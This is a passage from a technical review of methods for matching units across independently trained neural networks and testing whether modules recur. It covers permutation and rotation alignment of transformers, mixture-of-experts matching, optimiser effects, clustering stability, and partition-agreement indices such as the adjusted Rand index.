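- *semi-permutations*, which can also divide a unit or head into several shares, and which apply to ReLU units and whole heads;
- *orthogonal transformations*, meaning rotations and reflections, which apply to a stream with RMSNorm;
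- *invertible maps*, which apply inside a head.

They present each class as part of the next, although a semi-permutation can split a unit into two halves, which is not a rotation. Such splits could be a problem for one-to-one matching, because one head in run A may do the work of two in run B.

Their weight matching first absorbs the normalisation parameters and then goes through three steps, which it repeats until the result settles:

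1. Collect all the weights attached to the residual stream in tables R_A and R_B, and find the orthogonal matrix O that minimises ‖R_A − R_B O‖². If R_BᵀR_A has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the answer is O = UVᵀ.
2. In each layer, compare every head of run A with every head of run B. The cost of a pair is the squared distance between their query–key products plus the squared distance between their value–output products, with run B rotated by O. Linear assignment then picks the pairs.
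3. In each layer, match the MLP units by their incoming and outgoing weights, again with run B rotated by O.

Unlike the layers of an ordinary deep network, each MLP in a transformer connects only to the residual stream, so once O is fixed, linear assignment finds the best permutation of each MLP's neurons exactly. Finding O and the permutations together is hard.

In *learned matching*, Theus and colleagues started from this solution and adjusted O and the permutations by gradient descent to lower the loss of the averaged network. They tested it on Vision Transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, and on a small version of GPT-2. All the models had six layers and eight heads per layer. The Vision Transformers had about 3 million parameters, with 256 coordinates in the stream and 512 hidden units per layer. The GPT-2 models had about 45 million parameters, with 512 coordinates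 and 2,048 hidden units per layer. The table gives the loss barriers. In the permutation-only version, the stream's coordinates could change order but not rotate.

| Method | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
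| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Rotations were necessary to remove the barrier between the Vision Transformers. This is some evidence that the residual stream's coordinates differ between runs by more than their order, although the search may have missed a better permutation.

Theus and colleagues found that learned matching mainly refined the rotation and left the permutations of heads and MLP units essentially unchanged. In GPT-2, the barrier fell from 1.57 to 0.41 with practically the same pairs of MLP units. The large drop therefore doesn't show that the units were better matched, which is what matters for comparing modules. The unchanged permutations don't prove that the pairs were right either, since gradient descent is poor at changing permutations.

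They also tried permutations with fractional entries. These often improved the averaged network, but the reordered run no longer computed exactly its original function.

### The largest aligned models

The largest independently trained transformers that researchers appear to have aligned so far have about 7 billion parameters. Li and Shen used public models with identical architectures. They extended learned matching by adding the invertible changes inside each head and by transforming both models instead of only one. They prove that transforming both models makes no new alignments possible, but it made the optimisation easier. The table gives the barriers for some of their pairs. Pythia and OLMo are language models, and dashes mark pairs for which Li and Shen give no weight-matching result.

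| Pair | No matching | Weight matching | Both models transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | — | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | — | 1.53 |

The two models in each Pythia pair differ in training data, since one learned from the original text collection and the other from a version without duplicates. A pair of 1.8-billion-parameter models whose training data differed more had a barrier of 0.55, well below OLMo's, so neither size nor data alone explains the differences in barrier.

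These barriers make the averaged models look somewhat better than they are. Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on its test set. For Pythia-6.9B, the perplexity (the exponential of the loss, lower is better) was about 13 at both ends of the line, 9.7 a tenth of the way along, and 15.7 in the middle. The dip near the ends probably comes from fitting WikiText. The loss rises by 0.48 from that dip to the middle, compared with 0.18 from the ends. On other tasks, the aligned models did clearly worse than the originals. Pythia-1B correctly answered 84% of the questions in SciQ, a science test, and the interpolated model 64%.

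The evidence about individual units is even weaker. Li and Shen fixed the permutations of heads and MLP units found by weight matching, and when they let the permutations change, they stayed the same for every pair of models. But weight matching had barely lowered the barriers, and it had raised them for some pairs. Almost all of the improvement came from rotations and changes inside heads. So the result shows that large models can be brought into a common coordinate system in which averaging works fairly well, but not that their MLP units correspond.

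A learned rotation could lower the barrier by keeping the two computations separate, as Ito and colleagues did with permutations in image classifiers. There is some reason to doubt this, because the learned rotation in the small Vision Transformers stayed fairly close to the one from weight matching. To compare modules in models of this size, researchers would still have to check the MLP pairs directly by measuring their correlations on fresh text.

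*Transport and Merge* (2026) merges language models with different architectures. It uses optimal transport between activations, which does not have to pair units one to one.

### Experts first, then their units

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the MLP with several MLPs, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each contributes for a given token. All the experts contribute in a dense mixture, but only the few with the highest gate scores do in a sparse one. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) show in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that two changes involving the gate preserve the layer's function. The experts can be reordered along with their gate weights, and the same numbers can be added to every expert's gate weights, because the softmax that turns scores into shares depends only on the differences between scores. The paper also proves that, under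 mild conditions on the weights, a dense gate has no other symmetries.

Inside each expert, the hidden units can also change order. With four experts of 512 units each, there are 24 orders for the experts and 512! for the units within each one. The units cannot move freely between experts, so the matching needs two levels, one for the experts and one for the units within them.

To match the experts, Tran and colleagues need a way to compare two MLPs whose units are in unknown orders. Let A be the matrix of an expert's incoming weights, with one row per unit, and B the matrix of its outgoing weights, with one column per unit, both including biases. The *Gram matrices* AᵀA and BBᵀ are sums over the units, so the order of the units doesn't affect them. The cost of pairing expert i of one run with expert j of the other is

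√( ‖AᵢᵀAᵢ − A′ⱼᵀA′ⱼ‖² + ‖BᵢBᵢᵀ − B′ⱼB′ⱼᵀ‖² )

For example, an expert whose two units have incoming weights (1, 2) and (3, 0) has a Gram matrix with 10 and 4 on the diagonal and 2 in the other two places. Swapping the units gives the same matrix, but an expert whose units have weights (3, 1.2) and (1, −1.6), which are mixtures of the original ones, also has this matrix. A low cost therefore suggests that two experts work with similar directions of the stream, but not that their units correspond.

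Experts can also be compared by their gate weights, after subtracting the average over all experts so that a shared shift has no effect. With either comparison, linear assignment pairs the experts. Ordinary weight matching then pairs the units of the two experts in each pair. This problem can also be solved exactly because an expert has only one hidden layer.

Tran and colleagues tested the expert matching on 12-layer Vision Transformers with four experts in one layer. They tried all 24 orders of the experts, matched the units for each, and ranked the orders by loss barrier. A random order would have an average rank of 12.5. The orders selected using either matching cost had average ranks between 2.1 and 4.6, and their reductions in the barrier came within 3.4% of the best possible. Several orders apparently often gave nearly the same barrier, so even in this test a low barrier doesn't show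 which experts correspond. In a separate experiment on smaller Vision Transformers, the full procedure reduced the barrier to about 4% to 11% of its size without matching.

Tran and colleagues replaced the MLPs in a trained transformer with new mixtures of experts and trained only those. The rest of the network was identical in every copy, so the experts all worked with the same residual stream. If whole networks were trained from different random weights, their Gram matrices would be in different coordinates, and a researcher would have to align the residual streams before comparing the experts.

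Sparse gates make activation matching harder. The model's output doesn't depend on what an expert would do with tokens it never receives, so two equivalent experts can differ completely on those tokens. A fair comparison uses only tokens that reach both experts, and the correlations are unreliable if there are few of them. Whether experts in different runs specialise in the same material is a separate question.

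### Runs trained with different optimisers

An optimiser turns gradients into weight updates. AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, sets the step size separately for each weight. Muon, introduced in 2024, makes the update to each weight matrix about equally strong in every direction. Both also shrink the weights a little at each step. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, use earlier theory showing that AdamW can settle only where every weight is within a certain limit, while for Muon the limit applies to the singular values of each weight matrix.

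This difference can change which inputs a unit responds to. Zhang and colleagues construct a family of examples. One small case has four inputs: a = (5/6, 1/6), b = (−5/6, 11/6), −a and −b. The network has two ReLU units with outgoing weights of 1, and two solutions give the required output of exactly 1 for every input.

| | Incoming weights | Unit 1 responds to | Unit 2 responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
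| Solution within AdamW's limit | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | a and b | −a and −b |
| Solution within Muon's limit | (1.2, 0) and (−1.2, 0) | a and −b | −a and b |

The largest weight is smaller in the first solution, and the weight vectors are shorter in the second. With suitable limits, each optimiser can converge only to its own kind of solution. No reordering of the units turns one solution into the other, and Zhang and colleagues prove that any path between them, straight or curved, reaches a loss of at least ½. Here the two optimisers divide the same inputs between the units in different ways, so even a perfect matching algorithm would find no true matches between their units.

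The example is artificial and has only two units. Zhang and colleagues also prove that in sufficiently wide two-layer networks, the solutions within one optimiser's limit are all connected. The solution sets of two optimisers may overlap, depending on how strongly the weights shrink.

Their experiments used GPT-2 models trained on five text collections. For two runs with the same optimiser, they aligned the networks by learned matching and found barriers of 0.26 to 0.45 with AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 with Muon. When they used a path with one bend and trained its middle network together with the alignment, the barriers fell to at most 0.06. They also found a low-loss bent path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, using a larger model that they put at about 50 million parameters, although the dimensions they list imply about 150 million. Bent paths are little help in judging whether the units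 correspond, because training the middle network can repair a poor match.

Zhang and colleagues measured the stable rank of one weight matrix along the path from the AdamW model to the Muon model. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It rose steadily from 61 to 140, so the AdamW model relied much more on a few strong directions. A change of optimiser could therefore affect both weight matching, which mainly aligns strong directions, and modules built from weights, which depend on where the heavy connections are.

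The optimiser may also affect the residual stream. Rotating the stream changes the largest single weight but not the singular values, so AdamW, unlike Muon, could favour particular coordinates even though the network's function doesn't depend on them. It is safest to use the same optimiser for every run in a test of recurring modules, and to treat a change of optimiser as a separate, harder test.

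## Finding modules in each run and measuring their stability

After matching the units of two runs, the researcher divides each run into modules separately. The partition depends on the definition of a module, and repeating the same analysis on the same network can also change it. This variation between repeats limits how well the partitions of two runs can agree, so the researcher needs to measure it before comparing them.

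### Modules from the weight graph

The first method starts from the weight graph of Filan and colleagues and leaves out any units that lose all their connections to pruning. In a convolutional network, the edge weight between two channels is the sum of the absolute filter weights connecting them, rescaled to account for any batch normalisation. Modules can span several layers.

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem:

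1. Put the edge weights in a table A, and each unit's total edge weight on the diagonal of a table D.
2. Compute the k eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every unit, and strongly connected units tend to get similar numbers.
3. Treat a unit's k numbers as its coordinates and group the units with k-means. This algorithm starts from k random centres, then alternately assigns every point to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its points.

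In the six-node network from the first section, the first eigenvector has the same value at every node. The second eigenvector's values, up to scale, are 0.77, 0.70 and 0.60 for x₁, h₁ and y₁, and −1.01, −0.90 and −0.74 for x₂, h₂ and y₂. With k = 2, k-means therefore finds the division with the lowest n-cut.

The researcher has to choose k, the number of modules. Filan and colleagues used 12 in their main experiments and got similar results with 4, 7 and 10. With 2, none of their 40 networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled versions. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) instead groups the units of one layer by the similarity of their incoming weights, and takes the number of modules from the largest gap between successive eigenvalues. In a test of recurrence, a tiny difference in the eigenvalues could lead this rule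 to give four modules in one run and five in another, so choosing one number for all the runs is safer.

The comparison with shuffled weights tests whether a low n-cut reflects more than the mix of large and small weights. The table gives Filan and colleagues' results for pruned networks, each divided into 12 modules and compared with 50 shuffles, averaged over five runs. The L₁ penalty pushes weights towards zero during training.

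| Network, images and training | n-cut | Mean n-cut after shuffling | Runs below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, MNIST, L₁ penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10, dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

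The fully connected networks in the first row are reliably more modular than their shuffles, but the effect is small. On average, 74% of a module's edge weight leaves the module in the trained networks, against 77% in the shuffled ones. Among six public ImageNet classifiers, five had a lower n-cut than all 100 of their shuffles, and the sixth had a lower n-cut than 99. In ResNet-50, however, 34.4% of a module's edge weight left the module, against 34.9% in the shuffles. A partition can have a lower n-cut than every shuffle even when much of its edge weight runs between modules, and units whose edge weight is split between modules can easily change modules.

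A low n-cut doesn't show that the modules reflect the structure of the task, either. Filan and colleagues trained ten networks without dropout to memorise 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. All ten had lower n-cuts than their shuffles, with an average of 8.75, about the same as for MNIST. Networks that failed to learn random labels didn't have lower n-cuts than their shuffles, so the modules seem to come from learning, even though the noise had no structure for separate modules to specialise in. The task does have some influence. The n-cut was further below that of the shuffles when the network had to add two digits in each image than when both halves of the image showed the same digit.

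Some very low n-cuts are artefacts of a few units being almost disconnected from the rest of the network. This occasionally pushed the n-cut close to zero in networks trained with an L₂ penalty (weight decay), and Filan and colleagues retrained those networks until the problem disappeared. Nearly disconnected units probably also explain the very low scores of some shuffled networks in the table. In a study of recurrence, replacing such runs would bias the result, so it is better to keep them and report the size of every module.

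### Modules from similar units

Another approach groups units that do similar things, whether or not they are connected. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, computed a similarity for every pair of units in a layer and looked for the partition with the highest modularity Q. With similarities in place of edge weights, the earlier formula becomes

Q = Σ꜀ (s꜀ − a꜀²)

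where s꜀ is the share of the total similarity that lies between units of module c, and a꜀ is the share attached to its units. A unit's similarity to itself doesn't count. For example, suppose four units form two pairs, with a similarity of 0.8 within each pair and 0.2 between units of different pairs. Two thirds of the total similarity is then within the pairs, and Q = 0.667 − 2 × 0.5² = 0.167.

Finding the best partition exactly is again too hard for a layer of realistic size. Lange and colleagues first used eigenvectors to split the layer repeatedly in two, keeping only splits that raised Q. They then picked units at random and reassigned them, occasionally accepting a slightly worse partition to escape a local optimum. The search also determines the number of modules.

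They used four measures of similarity. The first two are *upstream* measures, which concern how the inputs affect the units, and the other two are *downstream* measures, which concern how the units affect the output.

| Measure | Two units are similar if | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | their activations vary together across images | upstream |
| Input sensitivity | small changes to the same pixels affect both | upstream |
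| Output sensitivity | small changes in their activations affect the same outputs | downstream |
| Loss Hessian | the effect of one on the loss depends on the activation of the other | downstream |

For output sensitivity, the similarity of units i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = (1/K) |Σₖ Σₒ (∂yₒ/∂hᵢ)(∂yₒ/∂hⱼ)|

where k runs over K images and o over the outputs. Each measure also has a normalised version, Sᵢⱼ/√(SᵢᵢSⱼⱼ), which stops units with large values from dominating. That makes eight measures in all. Two units that respond to the same pen stroke are similar upstream, but if one affects only the score for 1 and the other only the score for 7, their output sensitivity is zero.

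Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on MNIST, nine for each of 30 settings of weight decay, L₁ penalty or dropout. They discarded the 21 with less than 80% accuracy, which left 249, and used 500 untrained networks for comparison. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. The search usually found two to six modules per layer and about as many in the untrained networks, so the number of modules is weak evidence of what a network has learned.

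Lange and colleagues had expected dropout to lower Q by spreading each function over many units, but it raised Q more than the other two methods did, especially for the upstream measures. The number of modules hardly changed. They conclude that dropout had made the units within a module nearly identical, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off. In the example with four units, raising the similarity within each pair from 0.8 to 1 increases Q from 0.167 to 0.214 without moving any unit to a different module. They point out that this redundancy has little to do with modules in the ordinary sense of parts with different jobs.

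Their main result is that different upstream measures usually grouped the units in similar ways, as did different downstream measures, but the upstream and downstream groupings agreed little with each other. The upstream measures agreed only after training, and agreed little when regularisation was weak. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already there in untrained networks, which is less surprising because both use derivatives of the same outputs. Training reduced the gap between upstream and downstream partitions only slightly. MNIST may have no natural division into parts, so the gap could be smaller on other tasks.

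All these comparisons were between partitions of the same layer in the same network, so they provide no evidence on whether modules recur between runs, even though there were nine runs per setting. But they do show that a researcher must fix one measure before comparing runs. If run A's modules come from covariances and run B's from output sensitivities, the partitions will disagree even if the networks are identical. Trying all eight measures and keeping the one with the best agreement would make a spurious result more likely. If each measure had a 5% chance of showing spurious agreement and the measures were independent, at least one would do so about 34% of the time. The researcher should instead choose a measure that fits the question, such as a downstream measure for finding which units jointly produce an output.

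Maximising Q on the weight graph itself is also unreliable because the formula compares the graph with random wiring in which any two nodes may connect, whereas in a layered network only adjacent layers do. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, found that the Louvain algorithm, a fast method for maximising Q, therefore produced modules that extended over too few layers. Input nodes connected to many units made this worse. In their small networks for navigating grid worlds, they merged adjacent modules whenever this made the modules more isolated and brought the partition closer to one based on activations. Merging increased the agreement between the two partitions by about a third on average, but because merges were chosen partly to increase this agreement, the increase isn't independent evidence that the modules are real.

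### Weights that a subtask needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, object to grouping units into modules because a unit can merely carry signals for two unrelated computations, while separate weights do the computing. They therefore define a module as the set of weights that a chosen subtask needs.

To find the module for a subtask, the method freezes the trained network and learns a *mask*, which keeps or removes each weight. Each weight has a probability of being kept, which starts at 0.9. At each step, the method samples masks from these probabilities, measures the loss on the subtask, and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent. A penalty lowers the probability of every weight that isn't needed for the subtask. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half.

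Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network to compute a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. They presented the two pairs one at a time, so one set of weights could in principle have done both sums. With the mask for the first pair, the network got 100% of the first sums right and 1% of the second, which is chance. With only the weights outside that mask, it got 20% of the first sums right and 94% of the second, so it had learned addition twice, in largely separate weights. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, removing the weights that only one class needed mainly hurt that class. Without the weights that only aeroplanes needed, the network mistook aeroplanes for birds or ships.

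Masks have an advantage for comparing runs because the researcher specifies what each module does. The researcher can then check whether every run has a separate module for the second sum without matching any units, though checking whether the same weights do the job still requires a matching. Masks for different subtasks can overlap and can leave some weights out, so a set of masks isn't a partition.

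Csordás and colleagues compare masks by their *intersection over union*, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. This ratio falls when the masks differ in size, so they also divide the intersection by the size of the smaller mask. If one mask has 100 weights and the other has the same 100 plus 280 more, the first measure is 0.26 and the second is 1.

They also checked how reproducible the masks are. For each of ten classifiers, they chose ten pairs of classes and trained two masks per pair on the same frozen network. The average intersection over union was 93%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The significance of this depends on the size of the masks, since two random masks that each keep a share p of the weights have an expected intersection over union of about p/(2 − p). That is 5% if they keep a tenth of the weights and 82% if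 they keep nine tenths. Csordás and colleagues note that even a perfectly stable method could score below 100%, because if a network has two redundant copies of a mechanism, each mask could keep a different one.

### Why agreement within one network matters

Suppose two runs learned the same organisation and differ only in the order of their units, which we have matched perfectly. Finding the modules once in each run is then equivalent to finding them twice in one network. If repeated analyses of one network have an average agreement score of 0.7, the two runs will also score about 0.7, even though training produced no difference between their organisations. This average is the *ceiling* for agreement between runs. A score of 0.6 between runs is close to full recurrence if the ceiling is 0.7, but suggests that training had a substantial effect if the ceiling is 0.98.

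Small errors lower the ceiling quickly. If each analysis independently puts 10% of the units in the wrong module, only 81% of the units will be in the right module in both. Three sources of variation need to be measured separately.

K-means starts from randomly chosen centres and can end at a different grouping for each set of them, so programs run it several times and keep the best result. Filan and colleagues used the standard 10 starts for small networks, but used 100 for the ImageNet models because the clustering was less stable. The extra starts give a better partition but don't show how stable it is. To measure that, a researcher has to repeat the whole procedure, with 100 new starts each time, and compare the best partitions from each repeat. These may well differ, since a graph can have many partitions with nearly the same score.

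**The data sample.** Covariances, sensitivities and masks depend on the data sample, but a graph built from weights alone doesn't. The most detailed measurements of how much the sample matters come from work on circuits, which are small sets of connections responsible for one behaviour of a language model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) searched for circuits in GPT2-small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, varying the data but not the model. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index (intersection over union), which averaged 0.56 across models and tasks when they resampled the examples with replacement, 0.79 with newly generated datasets, and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. The first figure is surprisingly low compared with the second, because two resampled datasets should differ about as much as two new ones of the same size.

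Some of the variation comes from the network itself. When Méloux and colleagues computed each connection's effect exactly, without the usual approximations, the effect's standard deviation across inputs was still often about half its mean. The approximations increased the relative variation, and selecting a small set of connections turned modest differences in scores into different circuits.

The settings of the analysis mattered too. In one comparison, two methods found circuits of nine and six connections that shared only one, a Jaccard index of 0.07. When modules are this small, a single shared member can change any index of overlap a lot. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. A minimum can be set for modules too, but 0.8 doesn't carry over, because a circuit is a set of connections and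 a partition assigns every unit to a module.

A test of recurrence is meant to detect variation from training, which is easy to confuse with the other two kinds. Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*. They trained networks to predict how recorded neurons in animals respond to images. Each network learns a list of numbers describing each neuron, and because the neurons are the same in every run, the researchers can compare the groupings directly, without matching. For the baseline, they clustered these descriptions in three runs with the random seed of the clustering fixed. Earlier studies of this kind had found too little agreement to claim distinct cell types. Adding a term to the training loss that rewards well-separated clusters made the groupings more consistent between runs.

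A fixed seed doesn't remove the influence of the clustering algorithm, because the same random starting points can lie in quite different places relative to the data when the descriptions have changed. On a single network, a fixed seed would hide the variation completely, just as a fixed start does in matching.

### Decompositions of one fixed network

Two studies from 2026 measured how much the results of more elaborate analyses depend on their random seeds. The studies looked for features and mechanisms instead of groups of units, so they bear only indirectly on modules.

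A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of one GPT-2 model, with the same data in the same order, varying only the autoencoders' starting weights. Each autoencoder had 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

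On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing at least 95% of the time, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time. Longer training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%. Removing unstable features damaged the model much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often.

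Individual unstable features rarely recurred across seeds, but together they covered nearly the same part of the activation space in every autoencoder. The main directions of one seed's unstable features accounted for another seed's unstable features almost as well as for the features they came from. Some of this overlap is expected by chance, because the unstable features take up around 60% of the dimensions, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any direction on average. The agreement is more informative for smaller subspaces, where chance would produce much less overlap.

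Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data that show how this can happen. The data had 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. Similarly, two analyses could divide the same large group of units into different modules. The researcher can check for this by merging neighbouring modules and measuring whether the larger groups are more stable.

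In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters. Like the earlier split into singular values, their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts UVᵀ, with input direction V and output direction U. It aims for a set of parts where the model needs only a few for any one input. They decomposed the same model again with a different seed, matched each part to the most similar one in the other decomposition, and averaged the cosine similarities.

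| Compared between seeds | Average best similarity | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| U vectors | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| V vectors | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole parts UVᵀ | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Transcoders trained on each layer's activations | 0.81 | — |
| Transcoders trained on the model's output | 0.44 | — |

The figure of 0.28 for whole parts looks worse than it is, because the cosine similarity of two parts is the product of the similarities of their U and V vectors. It corresponds to a similarity of about 0.53 for each vector. All three figures are far above their values before training, but also far from 1.

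Transcoders, which replace a feedforward layer with a sparse substitute, were much more consistent when trained on each layer's activations. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network has a single right decomposition, and they don't take this consistency to mean that transcoders are more correct. They care more about whether the parts faithfully describe the network's computation. The same caution applies to modules, since an algorithm that always splits a layer in the same arbitrary way is perfectly stable.

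### Measuring the ceiling

The following procedure measures the ceiling for any of the three definitions of a module. Agreement can be measured with the adjusted Rand index for partitions (1 for identical partitions, about 0 for chance agreement) or with intersection over union for masks.

1. Before looking at any agreement between runs, fix the measure of connection or similarity, the number of modules or the rule for choosing it, the scaling of the weights, and the amount of data.
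2. Analyse each run 20 times on the same data, with a new random seed each time. If the final analysis keeps the best of 100 starts, every repetition must do the same. The average agreement over the 190 pairs of partitions is the ceiling set by the algorithm.
3. Split the data into two halves that share no examples, analyse the run once on each half, again with different seeds, and record the agreement. Repeat this with at least 20 random splits. The average is the ceiling set by the algorithm and the data together. For modules based only on weights, skip this step.
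4. Compare different runs in the same way, with a different seed and a different half of the data for each run.

Suppose the average agreement is 0.90 in step 2, 0.80 in step 3 and 0.50 in step 4. Two runs with identical modules would be expected to score 0.80, since the drop from 1 to 0.80 has nothing to do with training. The further drop to 0.50 still needs explaining. Step 4 also uses half the data to keep the comparison fair, because smaller samples give noisier partitions.

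Errors in matching units lower the agreement between runs but don't affect steps 2 and 3. To account for them, the researcher can copy a run, shuffle the copy's units, add noise to its activations as in the earlier test with a planted answer, and run the whole procedure on it, including the matching. If the agreement between the copy and the original is well below the ceiling, poor matching could explain much of the difference between runs.

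A low ceiling makes step 4 nearly useless, but the researcher can often raise it by using more data or fewer modules. The researcher can also count how often each pair of units lands in the same module over many repetitions, then cluster the units using these counts. The ceiling must then be measured by comparing the final partitions from two separate batches of repetitions. These choices should depend only on agreement within runs, not between them. Even then, stability can't be the only aim, because putting every unit into one module always gives perfect agreement.

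## Comparing partitions once the units are matched

After matching, every unit of run A has two module labels: its own, and the label of its partner in run B. Counting the units with each combination of labels gives a table of shared memberships. Suppose both runs divide 12 units into two modules of six, with these overlaps:

| | Module 1 of run B | Module 2 of run B |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1 of run A | 5 | 1 |
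| Module 2 of run A | 1 | 5 |

The modules' numbers are arbitrary, so a table with 1, 5, 5 and 1 would mean the same thing. Ten of the 12 units agree, which is less impressive than it sounds because the researcher can choose which module of run B to pair with each module of run A. With that choice, at least six units always agree, and random matchings of the units average 7.3 agreements.

The adjusted Rand index avoids this choice by counting pairs of units. Let N be the number of pairs, a the number that share a module in run A, b the number that share one in run B, and t the number that are together in both. By chance, about ab/N pairs would be together in both, and the index is

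ARI = (t − ab/N) / (½(a + b) − ab/N)

The 12 units form 66 pairs. Each run puts 30 of these pairs in the same module, and 20 pairs are together in both runs. The number expected by chance is 30 × 30/66, or 13.6, so the index is (20 − 13.6)/(30 − 13.6), or 0.39. It is much lower than 10/12 because each misplaced unit separates several pairs. The index is negative if two partitions agree less than expected by chance.

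The index measures how much two partitions agree, but not whether the agreement is statistically significant. There are 924 ways to choose six of the 12 units as run B's first module, and 74 of them, or 8%, give an index of at least 0.39. With 120 units in the same proportions, the index is only slightly higher, at 0.44, but a random choice of units would almost never give an index that high.

The term ab/N comes from random partitions with the same module sizes as the real ones. Gates and Ahn (2017), in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity*, object that many algorithms don't fix the sizes. In 400 k-means clusterings of handwritten digits, almost every one had a different set of module sizes. They propose a version of the index based on random partitions that share only the number of modules with the real ones. On the digits, the usual index was consistently higher than theirs.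 *Adjusting the adjusted Rand Index* (2020) uses another random model that lets the sizes vary.

The difference can also go the other way. Suppose each run puts 90 of 100 units in one module and ten in the other, and the overlaps are exactly what chance predicts (81, 9, 9 and 1). The usual index is about 0, but the version with only the number of modules fixed gives 0.40, because both runs have the same lopsided sizes. The usual index suits a test of recurrence better, because the test is about which units belong together, and whether the sizes recur is a separate result.

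### Other indices

*Adjusted mutual information* measures how much a unit's module in one run reveals about its module in the other. The entropy H of a partition is the uncertainty about the module of a randomly chosen unit, which is 1 bit for two equal modules. In the example, knowing a unit's module in run A reduces the uncertainty about its module in run B from 1 bit to 0.65, so the mutual information I is 0.35 bits. Random matchings give an average, E(I), of 0.07 bits, and the adjusted value is

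AMI = (I − E(I)) / (½(H_A + H_B) − E(I))

or 0.30. The unadjusted version, normalised mutual information, is best avoided because it favours partitions with many modules.

*Variation of information* is the distance H_A + H_B − 2I, which is 0 for identical partitions and 1.30 bits here. *Generalization of Clustering Agreements and Distances for Overlapping Clusters and Network Communities* (2014) gives its upper limit as twice the logarithm of the larger number of modules, which is 2 bits for two modules and 6.6 bits for ten. A value of 1.30 bits is therefore hard to interpret without the number of modules.

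*On comparing clusterings* (Gates, Wood and colleagues, 2017) proposes *element-centric similarity*, which scores each unit separately. For ordinary partitions, the formula reduces to the number of units that the unit's two modules share (including the unit itself) divided by the size of the larger module. The ten agreeing units each score 5/6 and the other two each score 1/6, so the average is 0.72.

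| Index | Example | Average over random matchings | Identical partitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.39 | 0 | 1 |
| Adjusted mutual information | 0.30 | 0 | 1 |
| Variation of information, in bits | 1.30 | 1.86 | 0 |
| Element-centric similarity | 0.72 | 0.55 | 1 |

The adjusted Rand index and adjusted mutual information can rank the same results differently. In *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015) compare two partitions with a reference that has three modules of 50 units. One partition reproduces the first module perfectly but swaps six units of the second with six of the third, misplacing 12 in total. The other misplaces only 10, but they are spread across all three modules. The adjusted Rand index is higher for the partition with fewer errors (0.81 against 0.79), while adjusted mutual information is higher for the one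 with a perfect module (0.77 against 0.74). Romano and colleagues recommend the adjusted Rand index when the reference modules are large and equal in size, and adjusted mutual information when the sizes are uneven and some modules are small.

Variation of information is useful for sorting many runs into groups because it obeys the triangle inequality, meaning the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. Element-centric similarity is best for finding which units recur. Averaging a unit's score over all pairs of runs shows whether it is consistently grouped with the same units. The measure also handles overlapping modules, such as the masks of Csordás and colleagues, but it doesn't correct for chance, so the researcher has to report the average for random matchings alongside it.

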